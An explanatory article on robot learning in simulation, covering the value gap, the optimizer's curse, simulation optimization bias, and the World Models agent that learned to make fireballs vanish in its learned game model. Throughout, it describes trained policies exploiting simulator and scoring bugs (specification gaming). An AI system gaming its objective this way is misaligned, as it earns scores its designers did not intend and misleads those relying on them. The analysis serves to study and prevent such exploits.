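# Why testing a learned robot policy in its own training simulator cannot expose simulator exploits

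## What a test in the training simulator measures

In simulation-based robot learning, engineers train a robot's control software inside a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, then move the trained software onto the physical machine. They favor this approach because simulated robots cost little, break nothing when they fall, and run in thousands of copies at once. The practice is now routine. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for multi-fingered robot hands, 54 of which train by trial and error in a simulator. Researchers once had to prove that a grasp would hold, but Abuelsamen writes that a good score over many simulated attempts now "stands in for the proof".

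No simulator matches the world exactly, so a robot trained in one can learn behavior that works only because of the mismatch. Testing the robot in that same simulator will not reveal that the behavior depends on the mismatch, however carefully the test is done.

### Learning to walk at a commanded speed

A humanoid robot might have to walk at whatever speed an operator commands. Its *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations (joint angles, body tilt, the commanded speed) into actions (target positions for the joints), perhaps fifty times a second. The policy is usually a neural network, and before training it makes the robot flail.

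The *training simulator* is the simulated world in which the policy learns. Its physics code advances the world in steps of a few milliseconds, using the current positions, speeds, motor forces and contacts to compute where everything will be next. Other code imitates the sensors, and the scoring code awards points. One run of the policy from start to finish is a *rollout*. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoids on this walking task with rollouts of up to 20 seconds, which ended early if anything but the feet touched the ground. Their scoring code had fewer than ten terms. It added points for matching the commanded speed and turning rate and for every moment spent upright, and it deducted points for a tilted torso, crossed feet, extreme joint positions and jerky commands.

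Reinforcement learning raises the score by trial and error, without anyone telling the robot how to walk. Thousands of simulated copies of the robot act on the current policy, with some randomness so that they try different things. The algorithm then adjusts the network to make the actions that led to more points more likely, and the cycle repeats. Seo and colleagues trained a walking policy this way in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut the time for a similar task to about 46 seconds on four larger cards, but they have yet to try the result on a physical robot.

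In symbols, the score of a policy π in a world M is its expected total reward,

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_t\right],$$

where R_t is the reward at step t, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and the expectation averages over rollouts. For tasks that a robot either completes or fails, the score is simply the success rate. Training searches for the policy with the highest J in the simulator. No physical floor or motor enters that calculation.

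### The value gap

The *simulated score* is a policy's average result in the simulator, and the *real score* is the average result of the same policy on the physical task. Any difference between what the simulator computes and what the real world would do is a *modeling error*. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, catalog dozens: simulators treat bending parts as rigid, let motors respond instantly, and ignore the sag in a battery's voltage under load. The *value gap* is what such errors do to the score of one particular policy, its simulated score minus its real score. Hence

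**simulated score = real score + value gap.**

This holds by definition, for every policy and every simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute value of the same difference and call it the performance gap. We keep the sign because errors can lower a score as well as raise it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced a series of failures in a simulated benchmark to the physics engine. After a policy correctly placed a can in a basket, the engine would calculate a two-centimeter overlap between the can and the basket wall, although they were not touching. Within one physics step, the can would shoot out at several meters per second, and the benchmark would record a failure. After a repair to the engine, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

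The scoring code can be wrong too. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success checks of three simulated benchmarks and found 40 defects that pass unfinished tasks and 21 that fail finished ones. One check accepted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 centimeters in the air, because the code checked only the command to open the fingers, not their actual position.

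A test in the training simulator measures only the left-hand side of the equation, the simulated success rate. A simulated rate of 95 percent may be a real rate of 93 percent plus a gap of 2 percentage points, or a real rate of 20 percent plus a gap of 75 points.

### Two worlds, one test result

Suppose the trained humanoid has not learned to step. Instead, it vibrates its feet against the floor, and the simulator's contact code turns the vibration into steady forward motion at exactly the commanded speed. The simulator may be right about how real soles respond on real concrete, in which case the physical robot also glides forward and the value gap is zero. If the simulator is wrong, the physical robot vibrates in place.

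With the same policy, code and random seeds, a test in the training simulator gives the same score whether or not the real floor matches the simulated one. Nothing in the computation refers to the real floor, so the score can't depend on it. The score is equally probable in either case, which means the likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it should not change the odds an engineer gave beforehand that the two floors match.

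One might object that engineers build simulators from measurements, so a high score in a carefully calibrated one must count for something. It does, but the credit belongs to the measurements. A standard theorem, the simulation lemma, shows how they help. In the form that *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) starts from, it limits the gap for any policy to

$$|J_{\text{sim}}-J_{\text{real}}|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

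where ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a single step and ε_T the largest total error in the predicted probabilities of the next state. Both compare the simulator with reality, so someone has to go and measure reality to learn them. The bound is also weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.97, the value Seo and colleagues preferred for walking, the highest possible score is about 33, and an ε_T of 0.01 already allows a gap of more than 5. At 0.062 the permitted gap covers the whole range of scores. The paper's own contribution is a tighter version, since the classical one badly overstates the possible gap when errors are large, but the tighter version needs the same measurements.

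In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot inside neural networks that had learned to predict the robot's motion from recordings. Inside those networks, at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes ended in a fall. In a separate physics model of the robot, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The recordings contained no falls, so the networks could not learn from them what falling looks like. The physics model is also a simulator, and Singh used no hardware, so these results do not measure how the policies would perform on a real robot. They do show that a policy can almost never fall in its training simulator and still fall in every episode in another simulator.

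Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, state the general principle that a score is evidence of a capability only if every policy that reaches that score has the capability. They compare a benchmark that fails this condition to a written driving test that candidates can pass by memorizing the answer key. Passing such a test is not evidence that a candidate drives well, although some who pass do.

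### More rollouts do not help

A test runs a finite number of rollouts, so its average also carries random error. If single results scatter around the simulated score with variance σ², the average of n independent rollouts misses the real score by an expected squared amount of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(\text{value gap})^2.$$

Only the first term contains n, the number of rollouts. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the 95 percent margin at roughly ±30 percentage points with 10 rollouts and ±10 with 100. The same calculation gives ±1 with 10,000. A value gap of 30 points stays at 30 points however many rollouts are run. The larger test is worse in one respect, because its narrow interval almost certainly excludes the real-world score, which the wide interval from 10 rollouts might have included by luck.

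A score based on few simulated episodes can have a large random error. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) repeatedly sampled six episodes for each of 54 task variants from a pool of 2,700 simulated episodes. Across 10,000 draws, the central 95 percent of overall scores ran from 30.65 to 38.51, a range wide enough to reverse many comparisons between policies. Running more episodes reduces this error. But *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) observes that, with existing methods, abundant simulation has not made estimates of real performance proportionally more reliable.

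Data from the physical task does reduce the second term. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run some trials twice, once on hardware and once in a matching simulated scene. They then add the average real-minus-simulated difference to the average of a large simulated test. That difference estimates the value gap with its sign reversed. The method reduced the number of hardware trials they needed by only 20 to 25 percent.

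### What such a test does catch

A simulated test is the quickest way to find the many faults that show up inside the simulator. The most obvious is unfinished training. Bohlinger and Peters scored each saved version of their walking policies over 2,048 rollouts of 20 seconds each, and found that one older algorithm had not reached the target after an hour of training.

Their evaluations also exposed a fault in an early version of the method. Every simulated robot acted with random noise during training, so the training data never showed what the policy did without noise. After about 45 minutes, the noise-free policy began to sink into a crouch, and it fell in up to 61 percent of evaluation episodes. Letting half of the robots train without noise solved the problem. Testing in the simulator was enough to find this fault because the policy failed under the simulator's own physics, whether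 or not those physics were right.

A *held-out test* uses scenes, random seeds or parameter values that training did not use, so it also detects policies that did well on a few lucky seeds or memorized their surroundings. On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm carries out chains of five tasks, Jiang and colleagues redrew the blocks' starting positions from the same range used in training. The best of the three policies they tested fell from 4.17 completed tasks on average to 3.14.

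Adam Gleave, then at the University of California, Berkeley, complained in MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* that researchers typically train and test reinforcement learning systems in the same environment, whereas they at least test image classifiers on new images. Held-out scenes partly address that complaint, but they still use the same physics, sensor and scoring code. If vibrating its feet pushes a simulated robot forward on the training floor, it will also do so on new floors generated by the same program.

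### Exploits and ordinary losses

Most policies perform worse on real hardware than in simulation, usually for reasons other than exploiting the simulator. *HandelBot* (2026) describes a piano-playing hand that did well in simulation and worse on a real keyboard, because the real controller and keys moved differently. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot let boxes slip because the simulator treated cardboard as rigid, while real cardboard dents at the edges. The behavior was sound, but the real task left less room for error than expected. The researchers' comparison in simulation also held on hardware, where policies trained on their data beat the alternative on all four tasks.

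A *simulator exploit* is behavior whose simulated score depends on a modeling error and is lost when the error is corrected. The gliding humanoid is an example because it would be unable to move forward if the contact code were corrected, whereas a robot that takes proper steps would stumble a little more but keep walking. The boundary is blurry because any policy fits its simulator to some degree, so the useful question is how much of the score remains after the correction.

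Exploits need separate treatment because training selects for them. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), on a swimming robot, argues that a fluid model that needs little computation is valid only for moderate motions, that a policy has no information about where that validity ends, and that "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The paper presents this as an interpretation that its experiments do not prove. Training also keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, which favors errors that happen to raise the score. Muratore, Gienger and Peters, in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the result "Simulation Optimization Bias", which is a form of the selection effect. When the error is in the scoring code, the exploit is also a case of specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated objective in a way its designers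 did not intend.

### When the simulator is the task

Testing in the training simulator is still appropriate for some purposes. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) separates two aims that published work often treats as one. Some researchers want to *solve* a simulator by finding the best policy for that particular program. Others use one as a *proxy* for learning in deployment, where a system has only one world to act in and every mistake has consequences. Researchers solving a simulator may run a thousand copies, reset them to any state, discard bad attempts and report the best policy found. Those using it as a proxy should run one copy, without resets, and count all the rewards earned during learning, including those from failed attempts.

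Go is the paper's clearest example of a simulator worth solving. A program that implements the rules of Go is the game, so the simulated score is the real score and the value gap is zero. The gap is also zero in the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, because anyone can check a solution exactly. The paper's protein-docking example fits less well, at least if the aim is a working drug, because a molecule that docks well in a program may still fail to bind in a test tube.

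Vandergrift and colleagues set aside the transfer of policies from simulator to robot because nobody working on it is confused about the simulator's role, though they note that solving a high-fidelity simulator is one step of such a transfer. A test in the training simulator is the right test for that step, since it shows whether the optimizer has succeeded. The problem arises when the same score is used to predict performance on the hardware. This can easily happen in another of their examples, where an engineer looks for the best controller for a simulated wastewater plant in order to assess the plant's design. They class this as solving a simulator, but the engineer intends to build the plant, and once it is running, the controller's score has a value gap just as a robot policy's does.

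## Why optimization finds the simulator's errors: a worked example

Suppose an engineer has many candidate gaits for the humanoid and keeps the one with the highest simulated score. Across the candidates, real scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. The simulator adds a modeling error to each gait's real score. These errors are independent of the real scores and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A gait picked at random therefore has an expected value gap of zero, but the gait with the highest simulated score is expected to score higher in simulation than in reality.

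### The best of many gaits

The two spreads together give simulated scores a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 points. The highest of 10 draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 100 averages 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Multiplying by 14.1 gives the winner's expected lead over the average gait in the simulator. Real quality and modeling error contribute equally to the spread, so on average each accounts for half of that lead, and only the half from quality carries over to the physical robot.

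| Gaits tried | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score | Best real score among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 65 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 82 |

Going from 10 gaits to 1,000 raises the winner's real score by 12 points, but it raises the simulated score by 24, so the value gap grows from 11 points to 23. The gait that is best in reality usually loses to a slightly worse one with a more favorable simulator error. The larger the errors, the less of the winner's lead is real. If their standard deviation were 5, the best of 1,000 gaits would score 86 in the simulator and 79 in reality. If it were 20, the scores would be 122 and 64.

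If the engineer retests the winner of the 1,000 in the same simulator with new random seeds, it scores 96 again, because the 23 surplus points come from how the contact code treats its foot motion.

A retest corrects the part of the overestimate that comes from chance. Suppose the engineer had scored each gait on only a few rollouts, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 to every score. The best of 1,000 gaits would then show about 106 points. A long retest in the simulator would lower that to 87, because luck with the seeds does not repeat, but the real score would be only 69. The retest would therefore remove only about half of the overestimate, though the drop could look like the full correction.

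### A rare bug and a large search

Errors that follow a bell curve are rarely extreme, but software bugs can cause extreme errors. Suppose one gait in 1,000 triggers a physics bug that adds 500 points to its simulated score, whatever its real quality. A search over n gaits includes at least one such gait with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, and any search that does will select one.

| Gaits tried | Chance of finding the bug | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score | Real score without the bug |
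|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 77 | 61 | 61 |
| 100 | 10% | 130 | 66 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 385 | 60 | 73 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 571 | 61 | 77 |

The scores are averages over many repeated searches. A single search over 1,000 gaits returns a winner that scores near either 96 or 550. As the search grows, the average simulated score keeps rising, while the average real score peaks at about 66, between 100 and 200 gaits, and then falls. With 10,000 gaits, about ten trigger the bug and the engineer is in effect choosing among those ten, so the real score falls back to what it was in a search over only ten gaits.

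Reinforcement learning changes one policy in small steps rather than drawing gaits independently, so these percentages do not predict how often a real training run will find a bug. Training may never find a bug that raises the score only for one exact sequence of movements. But if a slight vibration of the feet raises the score a little and a stronger one raises it more, training can follow those increases to the bug much sooner than random draws would find it.

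### Why the expected maximum is too high

The overestimate does not depend on bell curves. Write S_i for the simulated score of gait i and R_i for its real score. The highest simulated score is always at least as high as the score of any one gait named in advance. That remains true after averaging over the errors the simulator might have, and it holds for every gait, including the one with the highest expected score. Hence

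$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i S_i\Big]\;\ge\;\max_i\,\mathbb{E}[S_i].$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, because the maximum is a convex function. If the errors average zero for each gait, the right-hand side is the best real score among the candidates, so the winner's simulated score is on average at least that high. The two sides are equal only if the same gait wins whatever the errors are. An engineer has just one simulator, with one set of errors, so the average here reflects the engineer's uncertainty about those errors.

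The engineer will build the winner, so its own real score matters more. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this score also disappoints. Let w be the winner in the simulator and b the gait that is really best. Then

$$S_w-R_w\;\ge\;S_w-R_b\;\ge\;S_b-R_b.$$

The first step holds because b's real score is at least as high as w's, and the second because w scored at least as high as b in the simulator. The last expression is the modeling error of one fixed gait, which averages zero, so the winner's expected value gap cannot be negative. When the winner is chosen from 1,000 gaits, the gap is about 23 points, because its simulated score is 13.4 points above the best real score among the candidates and its real score is 9.5 points below that best score.

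The term "optimizer's curse" comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper about business decisions. The paper showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In its simplest case, the options are all equally good, so the highest estimate's lead over the others is entirely error. The expected disappointment is then 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates with three options and 1.54 times with ten.

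The effect shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the case of three evenly spaced options. At a spacing of one standard deviation of the estimates, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally printed. At a spacing of three, it is 0.07. Selection is therefore least reliable when the candidates are nearly equal, as they often are late in training because they are small variations on one policy.

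Shared errors reduce the gap that selection creates. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often have inputs in common, so their errors tend to be correlated, and an error that raises every estimate equally cannot change which option ranks first. If half of the variance of the gaits' errors were common to all of them, the average gap for the best of 1,000 would fall from 23 points to 13. Shared errors can still cause a value gap without selection. For example, a simulated floor with too much grip may inflate every gait's score by 20 points.

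### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to combine the estimate with what was known beforehand. In the gait example, this moves every simulated score halfway back to 50. The winner's 96 becomes 73, which is correct on average. Because every score moves by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same. The correction therefore improves the forecast for the winning gait but does not find a better gait.

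It also requires the engineer to know the mean and spread of the real scores and the spread of the errors. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where those probability distributions should come from. For a robot, they have to come from trials on hardware. Guessing them can produce a badly wrong forecast. If the engineer assumes bell-curve errors but the winning gait scored 550 by triggering the 500-point bug, its real score is about 50. Moving the 550 halfway back to 50 still gives a forecast of 300.

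### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore and colleagues brought this reasoning to robot learning, with a debt to Hobbs and Hepenstal, who in 1989 proved a similar optimistic bias for linear programs in a water-resources journal. Their setting is a family of simulators that share the same equations and differ in parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients. A policy with network weights θ scores J(θ, ξ) in simulator ξ. Training draws n simulators at random and maximizes the average score over them,

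$$\hat J_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i).$$

The simulation optimization bias is

$$b=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The first term is the best average score that training can reach on the n simulators it drew. The second is the best average score that any policy can reach over the whole family. By Jensen's inequality, the difference is never negative. In the gait example, this difference corresponds to the 13.4 points by which the winner's simulated score exceeds the best real one. The other 9.5 points correspond to what the paper calls the optimality gap. Its training algorithm, SPOTA, estimates this gap to decide when to stop.

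Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus and shoots a person straight up. The person wants the flight to be as low as possible on average, but doesn't know which planet it is and can adjust only how far the spring extends. The planets differ in gravity, spring stiffness and the spring's starting extension. A setting optimized on 30 random draws of the planet fits the mix of Mars and Venus in those draws, and the average height computed for it is too low. The bias was about 0.91 meters with 30 draws and shrank as the number of draws grew.

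Both terms of the definition refer to simulators. The second represents the physical robot only if the robot behaves like some member of the family, and Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real system. A *structural error*, one built into the equations or code that all the simulators share, raises both terms and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. With enough draws, the bias can come close to zero while every simulator in the family still rewards the same impossible gait.

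### Whether the optimizer is an adversary

Training maximizes the simulated score, and a simulator error affects the search only through that score. Researchers often describe the optimizer instead as an adversary that hunts for flaws in the simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, write that a powerful optimizer will "inevitably discover" the tiniest inaccuracies and exploit them. The difference between maximizing the score and hunting for flaws shows up when three selection rules choose from the same 1,000 gaits, without the rare bug.

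| Rule for choosing | Simulated score | Real score | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest simulated score | 96 | 73 | +23 |
| Largest error in the gait's favor | 82 | 50 | +32 |
| Largest error in either direction | 84 or 16 | 50 | +34 or −34 |

A true adversary would use the second or third rule. It would find larger errors than training does, but the gaits it chose would be no better than average in reality. Training uses the first rule, so it retains errors only as a by-product, and mostly those that raise a gait's score. An error that lowers the score can eliminate a gait that walks well. For example, a gait with a real score of 80 and an error of −20 scores 60 in the simulator, so training discards it. The basket simulator in which correctly placed cans shot into the air had this kind of error. A policy trained there would tend to learn to keep cans away from the basket wall, and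 you could not tell from its final score that it had abandoned better placements.

The adversarial description is accurate when one error is much larger than the real differences between candidates. When some of the 1,000 gaits trigger the 500-point bug, all three rules pick one of those gaits. "Inevitably" is fair for a very large search but too strong for a small one, since a search of ten gaits had only a 1 percent chance of including the bug.

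### Accuracy where the policy goes

The gait example treats each error as a single number attached to a whole gait. In a simulator, the errors occur at individual steps. How they add up depends on which situations the policy brings about. Let P(s, a) be the real probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, and let P̂(s, a) be the simulator's. Write V̂(s′) for the score that the policy would still collect in the simulator from state s′ onward. If the scoring code is correct, comparing the two worlds one step at a time gives an exact expression for the value gap:

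$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P(s,a)}\big[\hat V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(s,a)}\big[\hat V(s')\big]\Big).$$

Here d_π(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s in the real world. An error therefore contributes to the gap in proportion to how often the policy encounters it and how much it changes the future score. The contribution is positive if the simulated next state is worth more than the real one and negative if it is worth less.

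Replacing each term with the largest size it could have gives the version of the simulation lemma that Dann and colleagues prove,

$$|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P(s,a),\hat P(s,a)\big),$$

where R_max is the highest possible reward for one step and TV, the total variation distance, is half the summed difference between the two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with nothing in common. The visit counts d_π add up to 1/(1−γ), so putting the largest distance in every place gives back the transition term of the earlier worst-case bound. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, add a further term to that bound for errors in simulated observations. The term matters for robots that steer by camera, since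 a simulator can have perfect physics and still render the wrong picture.

A simulator can be accurate on average and still mislead because the weights d_π depend on the policy. Suppose a simulated humanoid is exactly right except when its feet vibrate quickly against the floor, where the simulator's predictions have a total variation error of 0.5. Such moments make up 1 percent of recordings of ordinary walking, so the average error on the recordings is 0.005. In the same simulator, a policy that has learned to glide by vibrating its feet spends 90 percent of its time in those moments, so its average error is 0.45. With γ = 0.97 and rewards of at most 1, an average error of 0.005 allows a gap of up to 5.4 points out of a possible 33, while an average error of 0.45 allows any gap up to the full 33.

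Dann and colleagues measure this mismatch with a coverage constant κ, the largest factor by which any policy of interest visits a situation more often than the data does. In the humanoid example, κ is at least 90. An error bound based on average accuracy must be multiplied by κ, and if the data misses a situation, there is no guarantee at all. More recordings of ordinary walking do not lower κ, because vibrating feet still make up only 1 percent of them.

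### Training a simulator against its worst policy

Dann and colleagues propose to build simulators with a different goal. A learned simulator usually minimizes its average prediction error over recorded data. They would minimize the largest value gap that any policy can produce:

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big|J_{M}(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big|,$$

where M is the real world and M̂ the simulator. This is a minimax objective, a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. The objective ignores errors that have no effect on the score. In the paper's example, a television shows static in the background of the scene. A simulator that leaves the static out predicts the video poorly, yet it gives every policy the right score.

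Searching through all policies for the largest gap is impractical, so the paper replaces that search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which it calls the Error-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical form of such a problem.) The states, actions and physics are those of the real world, but the reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error there, measured as the Wasserstein distance W₁. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the predicted next states to make them match the real ones. The theorem is

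$$\max_{\pi}\big|J_M(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big|\;\le\;\gamma L_v\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,W_1\big(P(s,a),\hat P(s,a)\big),$$

where L_v limits how sharply the simulated future score can change between neighboring states.

The theorem proves an upper bound, although the paper calls the result a duality and a formal equivalence. If no policy can accumulate much prediction error, no policy can have a large value gap. The converse does not follow, because a policy may accumulate large errors that cancel or leave its score unchanged. The bound also relies on smoothness. Where a foot switches abruptly from slipping to gripping, a tiny change of state can greatly alter the future score. L_v is then very large, and the bound is too loose to be informative. Walking robots make such contacts at every step.

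The resulting algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run a data-collecting policy in the real environment.
2. Train a critic, a neural network that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones.
3. Adjust the simulator to reduce the difference that the critic detects.
4. Train the data-collecting policy to reach situations where the difference is still large.

In practice, the policy's reward is half prediction error and half ordinary task reward. A policy rewarded only for prediction error might, for instance, mostly produce the chaotic motion of a fallen robot, which the simulator doesn't have to predict accurately for any competent policy.

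Dann and colleagues tested the simulators' accuracy on five standard control problems, from a pendulum to a two-legged running "cheetah" with a 23-dimensional state. They deliberately underrepresented the difficult regions, such as ground contacts and joint limits, in the initial data. Compared with a simulator fitted to that data in the usual way, the new method reduced prediction error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. Average error over all regions improved on four problems but worsened on the pendulum, from 0.055 to 0.076, even though the pendulum's error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it could request fresh samples from the difficult regions, while the standard simulator had only the biased data. Those samples could also start from any chosen state, which is not possible with a physical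 robot.

The paper's second comparison is fairer and closer to the problem of exploits. Each method collected a million steps in the real environment on each of four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, swinging up a pendulum, and reaching with an arm). The standard method gathered its data with a policy that maximized the task reward. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator and scored it in the real environment, repeating the procedure five times. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard method's simulators failed on three. The reward-maximizing policy's data had evidently not covered the situations that a policy trained from scratch in the simulator reached.

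The "real environment" in these experiments is itself a simulator, the physics engine MuJoCo, so the results show that the method closes the gap between a learned model and the program it imitates. Using the method on hardware would mean running the data-collecting policy on the robot. At fifty actions per second, a million steps would take about five and a half hours, and half of the policy's reward would come from moving the robot in ways that the simulator predicts badly. The paper lists this active sampling as a limitation, but the method can't find errors without it, because every reward in the Error-MDP is computed by comparing a simulated step with a real one.

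## An agent trained inside a learned copy of a video game

Dann and colleagues tested their simulators by training new policies inside them and scoring those policies outside. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) had already run a similar test on a video game. They trained an agent entirely inside a *world model*, a simulator that is a neural network trained on recorded experience, and then had it play the original game. The game is also a program, but it can stand in for the real world because the agent never trained in it.

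### The game and its copy

The game was *Take Cover*, a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the 1993 shooter *Doom*. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A rollout stops after 2,100 steps, about 60 seconds, and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive rollouts exceeds 750 steps.

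The agent had three parts:

1. An image compressor reduced each frame of 64 by 64 pixels to 64 numbers.
2. A predictive network took those numbers and the agent's action, and predicted the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player would die in the next frame. It also carried a memory from step to step, called its *hidden state*.
3. A small controller, which was the policy, chose the action from a weighted sum of its inputs. It had 1,088 weights, while the predictive network had about 1.7 million and the compressor 4.4 million.

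Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of random play and trained the first two parts on them. The predictive network could then replace the game. It received an action and produced the next frame in compressed form, and the rollout ended when the predicted probability of death passed 50 percent.

An evolutionary algorithm searched for the controller's weights inside this copy. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that each generation had 64 candidate controllers, each scored on its average over 16 rollouts. The search therefore selected controllers by their simulated score, as the engineer did when choosing among gaits, but repeated this selection every generation.

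### Five temperatures

The predictive network does not commit to a single next frame. It outputs a weighted mixture of five bell curves, from which the program draws at random. Separate curves can represent separate events, such as a monster shooting or holding its fire. A setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how random the draw is. In the usual formulation, it changes the weight p_k of each curve to

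$$p_k(\tau)=\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}},$$

and it also widens the curves when τ is above 1 and narrows them when τ is below 1. Suppose that one curve, with a weight of 5 percent, represents a new fireball and another, with 95 percent, represents none. At τ = 1 a fireball appears in 5 percent of draws. The share rises to 7 percent at 1.15 and 9 percent at 1.30. At 0.10 it falls to about one in six trillion.

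Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and scored each over 100 rollouts of the game. The figures after ± are standard deviations across rollouts.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | +1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | +1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | +277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
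| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 | – |
| Best earlier leaderboard entry | – | 820 ± 58 | – |

Someone who saw only the scores in the model would have picked the agent trained at 0.10, which was the worst of the five in the game. It averaged 17 fewer steps than random play, a difference small enough to be chance, but it was clearly no better than random. The agent that did best in the game ranked fourth of five in the model.

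Each agent's model score was measured at that agent's own temperature, so the column does not compare the five agents under identical conditions. Testing them all at 0.10 would not have helped, because fireballs almost never form at that setting and nearly any agent would survive close to the full 2,100 steps.

### How the agent made fireballs disappear

In their first experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the agent had learned to move in ways that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters in the model from ever shooting. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent's movements could make it vanish, which no movement can do in the actual game. The predictive network had learned only from random play, and some unusual sequences of moves led it to predict frames without fireballs.

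The controller's inputs made such sequences easier to find. Of its 1,088 inputs, only 64 described the current frame. The other 1,024 were the predictive network's hidden state, from which the network computed what would happen next. The controller therefore had access at every step to the variables that determined whether a fireball would appear, and the search could find weights that pushed those variables toward favorable values. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. When the agent plays the actual game, the predictive network still runs and supplies the same 1,024 inputs, but the monsters' behavior no longer depends on them.

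Withholding the hidden state would have blocked this route, but the controller would also have lost information about how things are moving, which a single frame can't show. In a companion experiment, a controller trained in an actual car-racing game averaged 632 points when given only the compressed frame and 906 when also given the hidden state.

The score of 2086 at temperature 0.10 has a different cause. At that setting the monsters fail to shoot no matter what the agent does, so the agent needs no special behavior to earn the score. Nearly all candidates survive to the cap, which leaves the search almost no basis for choosing between them. This is a shared error, like the simulated floor with too much grip. Its effect in the game was just as bad, because an agent that never faces a fireball in training does not learn to dodge one.

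### What randomness gained and what it cost

Raising the temperature countered both problems. Fireballs formed more often, so dodging them earned points. The added randomness also made the predictive network harder to steer. A controller that depends on one exact sequence of predictions fails when a random draw breaks the sequence, which lowers its average score over 16 rollouts. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the game: fireballs moved less predictably, and the agent occasionally died for no visible reason. An agent that survived for 918 steps in this model survived for 1,092 in the game.

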